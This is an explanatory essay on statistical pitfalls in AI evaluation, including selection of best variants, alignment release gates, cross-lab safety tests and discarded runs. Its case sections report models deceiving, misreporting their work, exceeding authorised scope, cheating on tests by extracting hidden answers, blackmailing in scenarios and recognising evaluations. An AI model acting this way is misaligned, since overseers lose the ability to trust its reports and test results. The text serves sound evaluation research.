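Shrinking scores towards the average removed little of the inflation in the simulation by Xu and colleagues, probably because they treated all 173 models as one group. Their pass rates differ so widely that the reliability is close to 1, so the method hardly changes any score. But the models competing for first place were a few strong ones with similar pass rates, among which luck mattered much more. Shrinking towards the average of that smaller group would have removed more of the inflation. An outsider correcting for hidden variants needs the average and spread of the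 developer's own variants, which only the developer has.

The economists Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed inference on winners, a method that uses the fact that the winner beat the runner-up. Without selection, the winner's score would follow a normal distribution around its true pass rate. Because it won, its score must be above the runner-up's, so the distribution is cut off at that point. The method estimates the true pass rate as the value that would make the observed score the median of this cut-off distribution.

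Suppose two models' scores have independent errors with a standard error of 1.8 points. If the winner scored 84%, the corrected estimate is about 80% when the runner-up scored 83.5%, and 83.9% when the runner-up scored 81%. The correction therefore shrinks as the gap between the scores grows. The estimate is also very uncertain after a narrow win, since a small change in the gap can move it by several points. The method assumes normal errors of known size and a known rule for choosing the winner, and Xu and colleagues note that every selection rule needs its own derivation. It also requires the runner-up's score, so it can't correct for hidden variants unless the developer reveals them.

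### Searching for a better prompt

These methods become harder to apply when a developer doesn't choose from a fixed list. Someone who tries a prompt, looks at the score, rewrites the prompt and tries again has no clear number of variants to put into a formula. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN for this situation. It starts after the search has finished:

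1. Freeze a shortlist of the best prompts or configurations, and take a set of tasks that the search did not use.
2. Split these tasks at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. Score the shortlist on the scoring part and give each candidate a weight, with higher scores getting more weight.
4. Use these weights to average the candidates' scores on the held-out part.
5. Repeat with other splits and average the results.

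The method calculates a margin of error by repeatedly giving each task a random weight and recording how much the result changes. The change includes each task's effect on the candidates' weights as well as its direct effect on the held-out scores.

SIREN's estimate is for a rule that picks a candidate at random, favoring those with higher scores. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues made each candidate's weight proportional to e^score, with scores between 0 and 1, which makes the weights almost equal. If three prompts have pass rates of 70%, 75% and 80%, the method gives about 75.2%, close to their average. A developer who correctly identifies the best prompt and deploys it would get 80%. A different setting would put more weight on the best candidate, but the method's guarantees require the weights to change smoothly with the scores, so they don't automatically cover a rule that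 always picks the top scorer.

The guarantees also hold only if the search has ended and the new tasks are independent of it. If the developer sees the result and then tries to improve the prompts, the next report will need another set of new tasks.

### Applying the audits to safety scores

These audits mainly concern capability. The 14 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues corrected cover programming, customer service, language, instruction following and answer quality. Yang and Chen's audit mostly covers tests of knowledge and reasoning. TruthfulQA, one of six benchmarks on the older leaderboard, is the closest to a safety test. It checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

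The best-of-k formula applies to safety tests, but the correlations from these audits may not, since they vary widely even among capability tests. In Yang and Chen's public families, the typical correlation between related models was 0.44 on the mathematics test and 0.83 on TruthfulQA. For 27 equally good variants on a 500-item test with an 80% pass rate, the best score would be inflated by 2.7 points at the lower correlation and 1.5 points at the higher one.

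The kind of training also matters. Yang and Chen trained ten variants of one model on pairs of better and worse answers, a method that developers also use to teach models to refuse. The typical correlation between these variants was 0.81, compared with 0.42 to 0.58 in their other families, because this training changed the model very little. Variants that differ only in their safety training might therefore make similar errors, so selecting the best one might inflate its score only modestly. But this evidence comes from one small family tested on knowledge and mathematics, and safety training could make variants differ more on harmful requests than on those subjects.

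An audit of safety scores would need each model's result on every prompt, because overall percentages don't show which errors occur on the same prompts. A leaderboard operator could also provide the number of private variants and a fresh score for each published one. If a developer releases the first variant that passes a safety threshold, the inflation also depends on that threshold.

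## Models that had to pass a safety test before release

Some developers keep training until a variant passes a safety test and then release it, rather than choosing the best of a batch. Every released model has passed this release gate, and outsiders rarely see the ones that failed. How the developer got a model to pass affects what we can infer about the model from the result.

### Resampling and training against the test

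In 2025, alignment researchers debated this kind of screening using an example. A developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intend. Only 10% of the ideas work. The developer's test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. Of 1,000 candidates, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned candidates, another 90 pass by mistake. If the developer tries ideas at random, discards every model that fails and releases the first that passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

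The developer could instead reward the model during training for passing. Suppose the test is easy to fool, so that a tiny change to a misaligned model's weights would turn a fail into a pass. Training will probably make that change before the much larger one needed to align the model. Nearly every candidate then passes, but the chance that the released model is aligned may still be 10%.

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, while the 10% is a guess about what training would do. Either way, the developer can truthfully report that its model passed.

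### Objections to the 50% figure

The example assumes each candidate has an independent 10% chance of being aligned. Critics pointed out that real candidates come from one research community and share most of their ideas, so they may well succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. The developer will eventually get a pass even if none works, so resampling leaves the overall chance at 10%. The number of failures before the pass then matters a great deal.

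| Candidates that failed before the first pass | Chance of alignment, independent candidates | Chance of alignment, all ideas work or none does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 1% |

Defenders of resampling accept that it helps only when some ideas work and others don't. Even if alignment turned out to be easy, they doubt that every idea would work, so they still expect testing to help. Real candidates are probably somewhere between the two columns, so a developer who reports the pass but not the failures leaves out useful evidence.

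A second problem is that few candidates may be aligned to begin with. If 1% are aligned, and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass the test as a misaligned one, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to about 2%. Even if the errors of different tests were independent, a model would have to pass seven tests of that quality to raise the chance above 50%.

The third objection is that training and selection are hard to separate. Developers don't draw ideas blindly from a list. They look at earlier results before deciding what to try next, which is already a slow kind of training against the test. Ordinary training also rewards many things that go along with alignment. Critics therefore prefer to compare whole procedures with the formula

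odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

Resampling gives odds of 1/9 × 9 = 1 that a released model is aligned, or a 50% chance. Now suppose that a developer uses the test early in training, while the model is still too weak to fool it, and that this raises the share of aligned candidates to 60%. Even if every misaligned model later learns to pass, 60% of the released models are aligned, compared with 50% under resampling. Testing early also requires fewer candidates, since resampling needs 5.6 on average to get one pass.

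Keeping a safety test out of training isn't always better. But a test that the developer trained on gives weaker evidence about the finished model, and someone comparing two developers' models usually has only the test results.

### Comparing a screened model with an unscreened rival

Suppose developers A and B use the same list of ideas. A releases the first candidate that passes a screening test, while B trains one candidate and releases it whatever the result. A's model has a 50% chance of being aligned and B's has a 10% chance. A's model is certain to pass the screening test, while B's has an 18% chance of passing it.

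Now both take a second test that is equally accurate and makes its errors independently of the first. A's pass rate falls to 50%, with 45% from aligned models and 5% from misaligned ones, and B's stays at 18%. Anyone who knows the test's error rates can find the true shares of aligned models, 50% and 10%, by subtracting 10 percentage points from each pass rate and dividing by 0.8. A buyer should prefer A's model. But A's list of ideas is no better than B's for a third developer who can do only one training run.

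All this assumes that the second test is independent, meaning that misaligned models that passed the first test are no more likely than other misaligned models to pass the second. The table shows what happens when they are more likely to pass. The second test still passes 10% of all misaligned models, but more of those models had also passed the first.

| Share of A's misaligned models that pass the second test | A's pass rate | B's pass rate | Aligned share of A's models after passing both tests |
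|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 50% | 18% | 90% |
| 50% | 70% | 18% | 64% |
| 100% | 95% | 18% | 47% |

In the last row, the second test rejects only aligned models, so passing it makes alignment slightly less likely than after the first test. An auditor might notice that something is wrong, because even a group of entirely aligned models should pass only 90% of the time. The error in the middle row is harder to spot, because the correction gives an aligned share of 75%, which looks plausible but is well above the true 50%.

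A test with new prompts corrects for models that passed the release test because its prompts happened to suit them, but it is not independent of that test. A misaligned model that passed by detecting that it was being tested will probably detect the new test too, and pass again.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that roughly illustrates such behaviour. The researchers told ordinary models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then gave them 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public refusal test. When the instruction applied to every request, the models' estimated refusal ability rose sharply. The models would presumably have been just as cautious with new requests of the same kind.

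A check for odd patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones, flagged only 35% of these runs, at a setting where it also flags 10% of genuine models. Comparing each model's result with its own earlier results flagged 84%. The earlier results helped because they came from before the model was instructed to be cautious. A model that has behaved well in every test from the start would not show this difference between earlier and later results.

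### Which checkpoint the developer tested

A developer saves many checkpoints (copies of a model at different stages of training), and its safety tests may influence which one it releases. This is another way of picking the best of k variants. Luck should add less to the winner's score when the checkpoints come from one training run than when they come from several.

At least one developer has changed models before release because of a poor safety result. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's 2026 system card for two models released in November, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". If a developer reruns the same jailbreaks after such a change and publishes the new score, that score will reflect fixes for known failures as well as any general improvement. Testing with new jailbreaks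 would help separate the two.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. This is a sensible way to learn what the model itself might do, but it doesn't give the rate for the version customers use, which has the classifiers on.

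To interpret a published safety score, a reader needs to know which checkpoint the developer tested and whether the model changed afterwards. The reader also needs to know how many candidate models the developer tested and whether their scores affected which one it released.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Release gates sometimes stop a model. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or on reporting its work to the user.

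Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult, and that OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that stayed within its authority. If developers withhold models that are persistent but exceed their authority, the trade-off between persistence and staying within authority will look weaker among released models than among all the models developers trained. One case can't show how large this effect is.

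The rejected model may also still influence later ones. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI planned to keep the model's base for further reinforcement learning (training by reward). That plan falls somewhere between the two procedures in the 2025 debate, resampling (discarding the model and starting again) and training against the gate (training the model further on the tests it failed). Training it on different material and keeping those tests aside would preserve more of their value.

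OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the earlier cancellation as a step to establish stronger safeguards. In the system card passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. A model can evidently meet OpenAI's release standard even if it does worse than its predecessor on some measure of reporting.

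OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised evaluations. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading over time and takes similar scores as a sign of losing ground. The scores alone can't support that conclusion, since a model may recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. But the signs of recognition are a good reason to give less weight to the similarity between the two models' results.

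### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its in-house safety tests on both companies' released models. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. These models are now old, but the exercise is still a useful example of how a test's history affects a comparison.

OpenAI (2025) and Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe how each company built its tests. Several of the tests began as a way for the company to find weaknesses in its own models.

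| Test | Whose test | What it was built around | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's | OpenAI | Conversations that human testers had found by probing particular OpenAI models | Claude models slightly ahead of o3 |
| Scheming in 13 simulated tasks | OpenAI, with Apollo Research | Almost all tasks developed against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models | Almost no difference between the companies |
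| Short factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Questions meant to be hard for ChatGPT | Claude models refused far more often; correct-to-incorrect ratio about the same as o3's |
| Blackmail and similar harmful acts | Anthropic | Claude's known problems | GPT-4.1 roughly level with Claude Sonnet models |

Prompts built around one company's failures should favour the other company, as they did in the filtering experiments. OpenAI says Claude's good result on conflicting instructions was expected for this reason, and that Claude may have other weaknesses the test doesn't cover. But OpenAI also runs this test as part of its own releases. If it used earlier results to improve o3 or to decide whether to release it, o3 would have had an advantage the Claude models lacked. The published results can't separate these two effects.

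Each company's test setup tended to favour its own models. Bowman and colleagues ran most of their tests with software that Anthropic had optimised for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all transcripts. A Claude model also acted as the judge. OpenAI's automatic grader for a jailbreak test made more mistakes on Claude's answers than on other models', often by marking a tactful refusal as a failure. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's researchers concluded that grader errors caused most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's own reasoning models on that test.

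Neither company claimed to have produced a ranking. OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons". Bowman and colleagues gave low priority to precise numerical comparisons, and regarded the blackmail scenarios as proof that models from both companies will blackmail under some prompts. The researchers modified the scenarios for o3 and o4-mini, so those models' blackmail rates of 9% and 1% aren't comparable with the others.

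An exchange like this could allow a fairer comparison if both companies tested the same behaviour on the same scale. Suppose that on company A's test, A's model fails 12% of the time and company B's fails 8%. On B's test, A's model fails 7% of the time and B's fails 13%. A's model is therefore 4 points worse on A's test and 6 points better on B's. If both tests penalise their own developer's model equally, averaging the two gaps cancels the penalty. A's model is then 1 point better, and the penalty is 5 points. This calculation isn't possible for the 2025 tests because they covered different behaviours.

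### Correlations across released models

Researchers can also check whether two safety tests are independent by running both on many models and correlating the scores. Such studies nearly always use released models.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability. They scored 26 chat models on 12 capability tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then combined each model's results into one capability score, using the weighted sum that varies most from model to model, which captured about 71% of the variation. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark arranged so that a higher score means safer.

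| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Even treatment of demographic groups | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated 0.68 with each other on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that by quoting the right benchmark, a developer could present a model as safer when it was only more capable, a practice they call safetywashing. They also found that more capable models were generally more sycophantic.

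These correlations come from models ranging from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to models more than a hundred times larger, and a wide range of capability makes correlations larger. If the spread of capability were half as wide and the relation were linear with even scatter, TruthfulQA's correlation would fall from 0.81 to about 0.57. It could be lower still among leading models with similar capabilities, so the study doesn't show that a difference in TruthfulQA scores between two of today's best models mainly reflects a difference in capability.

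The study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues is newer and larger. Two of its lead researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. They gave eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 items in all, to 192 models and analysed the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing. For each item, the probability of a safe answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability on that benchmark, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates models just above that difficulty from those just below. Unlike a raw pass rate, θ can be used to compare models that answered different items.

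The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and looked for a few underlying traits that could account for the correlations. They used the 134 models with complete scores. One trait explained only 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%:

- Refusal strictness. Abilities on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless requests that merely look harmful.
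- Truthfulness. This trait, which mainly reflects TruthfulQA and the refusal test Do-Not-Answer, was almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- Contextual harm. AdvBench and a health benchmark formed this group, which correlated at 0.65 with refusal strictness.

The names are the researchers' own summaries, and they accept that the data can't cleanly decide between two traits and three.

The figures give an idea of how requiring models to pass one refusal test would affect their other scores. If a developer released only the top 20% of its variants by HarmBench ability, and the same correlations held among its variants, the average would rise by 1.40 standard deviations on HarmBench and 1.25 on SORRY-Bench, and fall by about 1 on OR-Bench-Hard. SORRY-Bench uses different prompts, but it would mostly measure the trait the developer had already selected for. The released models would refuse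 more harmful requests, but that would be little evidence about their truthfulness. Comparing them with an unscreened rival on an average of several refusal tests would count that one trait several times and hide the loss on harmless requests.

### Whether release gates narrow the range

Withholding models with poor safety scores should narrow the range of scores among released models (range restriction). This probably happens within some companies, since recent OpenAI models scored almost perfectly on an older safety test, although better training would also raise scores and narrow their range.

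Models across the whole market still vary a lot. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could tell apart 99.5% of pairs among the 134 models on at least one benchmark, using tests of only 40 items. Developers have different standards, and the models range from 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. Release tests may therefore narrow the differences between models from the same company much more than those between companies.

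Some of the narrowing would be invisible in such data. The researchers removed 188 items, either because models gave no answer or because every model got the same result. Removing items with uniform results is reasonable, because they can't help distinguish the models. But many rejected variants might have answered a request that every released model refuses. In that case, an analysis of released models would discard the items on which the safety test worked best.

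Thorndike's formulas for correcting range restriction fit this problem poorly because they need the spread of scores among all candidates. A university can calculate that from its applicants' test results, but an outside researcher doesn't have the scores of unreleased models. Suppose a safety test correlates 0.30 with some measure of misuse among released models. The corrected correlation is 0.35 if the full pool's spread was 1.2 times as wide, and 0.53 if it was twice as wide. Without the rejected models' scores, there is no good reason to prefer either figure.

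A different problem arises when nearly every released model refuses every request and so scores at the ceiling. The scores then have almost no variation to correlate with other measures, and the linear relationship that the formulas extrapolate may not exist.

The models are also related, so a researcher has fewer independent cases than models. Of the 192 models in the item-response study, 36 are versions of Qwen, and many of the others share a developer, training data or a base model. Even with 26 unrelated models, a correlation of 0.30 would have a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.62, and a correction would widen it.

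The hardest problem may be defining the full group of candidates from which the safety test selected. A university can count its applicants, but a developer could count every training run, every saved checkpoint, or only the checkpoints it considered releasing. Each count would give a different spread of scores and a different "corrected" correlation. Candidates that fail may also be trained further and then released, as could happen with the base of GPT-6.1 Astra. In that case, there is no fixed pool of candidates to count.

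### Keeping records of rejected variants

Developers could avoid most of these corrections by logging the variants they reject. A workable log would cover every checkpoint put through the release tests, recording which model it came from, its result on every prompt, the release decision, and any later training.

The pass rate and the number of failures before the first pass would then be known. The developer could calculate correlations among all candidates without Thorndike's formulas and see which prompts separated released variants from rejected ones. Outsiders wouldn't need access to the models. A developer worried about secrecy could give the log to an auditor and publish only the totals.

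Unlike universities, developers can also run new tests on the candidates they reject, because a rejected model stays in storage. They could replay real conversations with the model to estimate how often it would have misbehaved in use, which would show whether the release test rejects the right models.

A developer can't tell from a log alone whether two tests make independent errors. In the example with 1,000 candidates, about 180 pass each test. About 90 pass both if the tests' errors are independent, and about 171 do if the same misaligned models pass both. But two nearly perfect tests would agree just as well in a pool where 18% of the candidates are aligned. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs models it has deliberately made misaligned, so that it can check whether those that pass the first test also pass the second. Such models may be easier to catch than ones that became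 misaligned by accident, a limitation that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge for their own instructed models.

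## Runs discarded because of how the model behaved

When an evaluator discards runs after a test because of how the model behaved, each model's behaviour determines which of its runs count. Even if the evaluator applies the same rule to two models, their remaining runs may differ in which prompts they cover and in how the models approached those prompts. Filtering prompts before a test can also favour one model, but both models still face the same prompts.

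If a server crashes at random, discarding the interrupted runs makes the comparison less precise but doesn't favour either model. But evaluators also discard runs in which the model mentions a test, cheats, refuses or writes nonsense. These discards depend on how the model behaved, so they can favour one model over the other.

### Two models that misbehave equally often

Suppose models A and B each misbehave in 20 of 100 runs. The evaluator worries that models behave better when they suspect a test, and so drops every run in which the model mentions one.

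| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour in all runs | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Dropped runs | 5, none with misbehaviour | 40, two with misbehaviour |
| Misbehaviour in the remaining runs | 20 of 95 (21%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Possible rate without any suspicion of a test | 20% to 25% | 18% to 58% |

After filtering, B looks much worse than A because it mentioned tests more often and mostly behaved well in those runs. If B stopped mentioning tests but otherwise behaved as before, its filtered rate would fall from 30% to 20%. A developer could therefore improve this score by training a model not to mention that it suspects a test.

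The evaluator knows how B behaved in the 40 dropped runs, but not how it would have behaved in them without suspecting a test. Using the 30% figure means assuming that B would have misbehaved as often in those runs as in the other 60. Without that assumption, the evaluator can only say that B's rate is between 18%, if it would have behaved well in all 40 runs, and 58%, if it would have misbehaved in all of them. The same calculation gives 20% to 25% for A, so even before accounting for sampling error, B could be anything from 7 percentage points better than A to 38 points worse.

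### Lee's trimming bounds

The economist David Lee published a sharper method in 2009, which *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) restates. In this example, it compares the models only on prompts where neither would mention a test. It assumes that if B doesn't mention a test on a prompt, A wouldn't either.

Suppose both models took the same 100 prompts. Under Lee's assumption, the 60 prompts that remain for B also remain for A. A has 95 runs left, so the other 35 must be on prompts where only B mentioned a test. An evaluator with only the totals doesn't know which 35 these are, and so tries both extremes. Removing 35 runs without misbehaviour leaves A with 20 bad runs out of 60, or 33%. Removing all 20 bad runs and 15 others leaves A with no bad runs. B's rate on these prompts is 30%, so B is between 3 points better than A and 30 points worse.

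That range is 33 points wide, down from 45, but it still doesn't show which model is safer. It also leaves out the 40 prompts that made B suspicious, so it can't be used to compare the models on those.

Lee's bounds are more useful when the filter removes similar shares of runs from both models. If B had lost only 10 runs, two of them bad, the bounds would put B between 2 points better than A and 3 points worse. The simpler calculation would put it between 7 points better and 8 points worse.

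*Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) argues that requiring the filter to work in the same direction in every case is a strong assumption, and develops a weaker, probabilistic version. The objection applies to language models, which may mention a test in one run but not in the next on the same prompt. A may also mention a test more often than B on chemistry questions but less often on programming tasks. Evaluators can handle this variation between topics by trimming separately within each topic, which also tends to narrow the bounds.

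Evaluators who have the individual results for shared prompts can check the assumption by seeing whether B also mentioned a test on the five prompts where A did. They can also compare the models directly on the prompts where neither model mentioned one, without trimming anything.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) show how much the treatment of discarded runs can matter. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it included exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

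| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR reports that discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Without those tasks, the estimate depends heavily on extrapolation from shorter ones. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

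The other two treatments match the two extremes in the example of A and B. A model that cheated on a task might have solved it honestly if it had tried, so counting every such run as a failure may understate what it can do. Counting them all as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and the highest is far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks.

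The choice also affects the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the standard method puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, but based this on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

Cheating on a safety test is itself misbehaviour, so an evaluator who discards runs in which the model cheated removes part of what the test should count.

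### Runs that mention a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-32B about 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests. The model refused in 44.7% of all the runs they could grade, but in only 34.7% of those where it didn't mention a test. Dropping the runs that mentioned a test would remove a third of the data and make the model look less cautious. Most tests would probably lose a smaller share of their runs, because the researchers had picked the 55 requests that drew the most mentions.

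About 4 points of the 10-point drop arise because the filter removes more runs from some prompts than from others, which changes the mix of prompts. If every prompt gets equal weight, the refusal rate in runs without a mention is 38.8%. That is about 6 points below the 44.7% figure, which already weights the prompts almost equally, so those 6 points reflect differences between runs on the same prompt. An evaluator can remove the other 4 points by averaging within each prompt first, then across prompts.

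The remaining 6 points still don't show how the model would have behaved if it had not been suspicious. Its overall refusal rate would have been between 23%, if it had refused in none of the dropped runs, and 56%, if it had refused in all of them.

The evidence on whether suspicion changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning that expressed suspicion changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. There is little reason to drop the runs if the effect is small, but if it is large, a filter that catches only stated suspicion will leave many affected runs in.

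How often a model mentions that it may be in a test is a poor guide to how often it recognises one. *A Model Organism* reports figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude Opus. Spontaneous mentions of a test fell from 11.0% for version 4.5 to 2.3% for version 4.6. But when the Institute asked the models afterwards, the share of tests they identified rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. Discarding runs with spontaneous mentions would therefore remove almost five times as large a share of runs from version 4.5, even though it recognised fewer tests.

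*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar mismatch in six open models. Each model's internal activations distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. A grader checked 3,000 answers per model for signs that the model was aware of being tested, and flagged between 0.17% and 6.10% of them, mostly as weak or ambiguous. The internal signal was barely related to which answers the grader flagged. A strict filter would have removed almost none of the answers from any of the six models.

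Few of these studies simply delete the runs. Zhuang and Aranguri report refusal rates separately for runs with and without a mention of tests, so readers can see how filtering would change the rate. Heidari and colleagues also describe an outside evaluator that declined to give any alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned tests so often. That was reasonable if most runs were affected, since the few remaining runs could have been very unusual.

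### Incoherent answers

In the emergent-misalignment experiments, Betley and colleagues chose their main questions after seeing the answers, and they also filtered the answers. A grading model gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for coherence and one for alignment. Researchers usually drop answers with a coherence score of 50 or less and count a remaining answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30.

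Exclusion rules differ between studies. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, also dropped answers without a numerical alignment score, such as refusals, and in some experiments dropped answers that were mostly program code. In one variant they raised the coherence threshold to 99.

The filter exists because training or tampering can damage a model so badly that it writes nonsense, which is a different problem from harmful intent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) shows how such damage can confuse the results. The researchers added a signal to a model's internal activations that made its answers more misaligned as the dose increased. Beyond a certain dose, most answers were incoherent, so the share of all answers that were both coherent and misaligned fell. A reader could have mistaken this for a recovery, but most of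 the remaining coherent answers were misaligned, and at the highest dose all of them were. Readers need the number of incoherent answers to interpret either percentage.

The number of answers the filter removes varies a lot between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and compared them with the original versions. The share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 23.0 for Ministral-3-14B, but by only 0.1 for Qwen3.8-27B. They warn that where the drop is large, the results come from a "smaller and possibly skewed subset of responses".

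Domingues and colleagues then repeated the analysis using only items that both the original and the trained version answered in a form they could score. The new results had a rank correlation of 1.00 with the old ones, and changing the coherence threshold to 30 or 70 hardly altered the order of the models. So the filter probably doesn't explain which models changed most. But the rank correlation could be perfect even if every effect were somewhat too large or too small, and the check can't show what a model would have said in place of nonsense.

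A control group doesn't always solve the problem, because the filter can affect the controls more. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Qwen3 had an average coherence score of 51.2 after training on insecure code and 45.6 after training on secure code. Qwen3.5 showed the reverse, with 42.5 after insecure code and 76.7 after secure code, and the alignment score for its insecure-code version is based on only 140 usable judgements from 240 answers.

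Two studies publish enough data to calculate the extremes. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained models on unusual aesthetic preferences or on scatological ones, and collected 1,200 answers from each. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, showed Gemini 3.1 Pro reckless financial advice, either as example answers or as documents to consult, before asking it unrelated questions.

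| Model or condition | Answers dropped as incoherent | Misaligned among those kept | Range if none or all of the dropped answers were misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues: aesthetic preferences | 282 of 1,200 | 5.9% | 4.5% to 28.0% |
| Gupta and colleagues: scatological preferences | 161 of 1,200 | 4.5% | 3.9% to 17.3% |
| Liu and colleagues: advice as examples | 3 of 128 | 40.0% | 39.1% to 41.4% |
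| Liu and colleagues: advice as documents | 20 of 128 | 0.0% | 0.0% to 15.6% |

The ranges for Gupta and colleagues' two models overlap almost entirely, so readers can't tell from the filtered rates which model is more misaligned. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the filter removed nearly seven times as many answers from one condition as from the other, but the rate with examples is still at least 23 points higher under the most unfavourable assumption. Unequal exclusions don't always undermine a result, but readers need the exclusion counts to judge whether they do.

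### Reporting the exclusions

An evaluator should first report the result for all runs, then how many runs were removed from each model, why they were removed, and how many of them contained misbehaviour. The filtered result should come last, with the range of results that the removed runs allow. The evaluator should also set the exclusion rule before seeing the results, since someone who tries several coherence thresholds can pick the one that gives the preferred answer.

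Liu and colleagues come close to this. For their main rate, they keep incoherent answers in the total and count them as not misaligned. They also report the filtered rate, the unfiltered rate and the number of answers removed in each condition. Keeping every answer in the total avoids comparing different subsets, but it can make a broken model look safe, so the number of incoherent answers has to appear next to the main rate.

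Refusals need the same treatment. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) excludes runs without a usable answer from its violation rates, and acknowledges that this favours models that refuse to start hard tasks. It prints the number of unanswered runs beside every rate so readers can correct for this. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which repeats psychology experiments on language models, giving the model a persona sharply reduced its refusals. Comparing answers with and without a persona would therefore mean comparing different samples, unless refusals were counted too.

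If the range is too wide to answer the question, changing the filter won't help much, and the evaluator needs new runs that are less likely to have the same problem. For evaluation awareness, the new runs could start from real conversations, which GPT-5.2 rarely labelled as tests.
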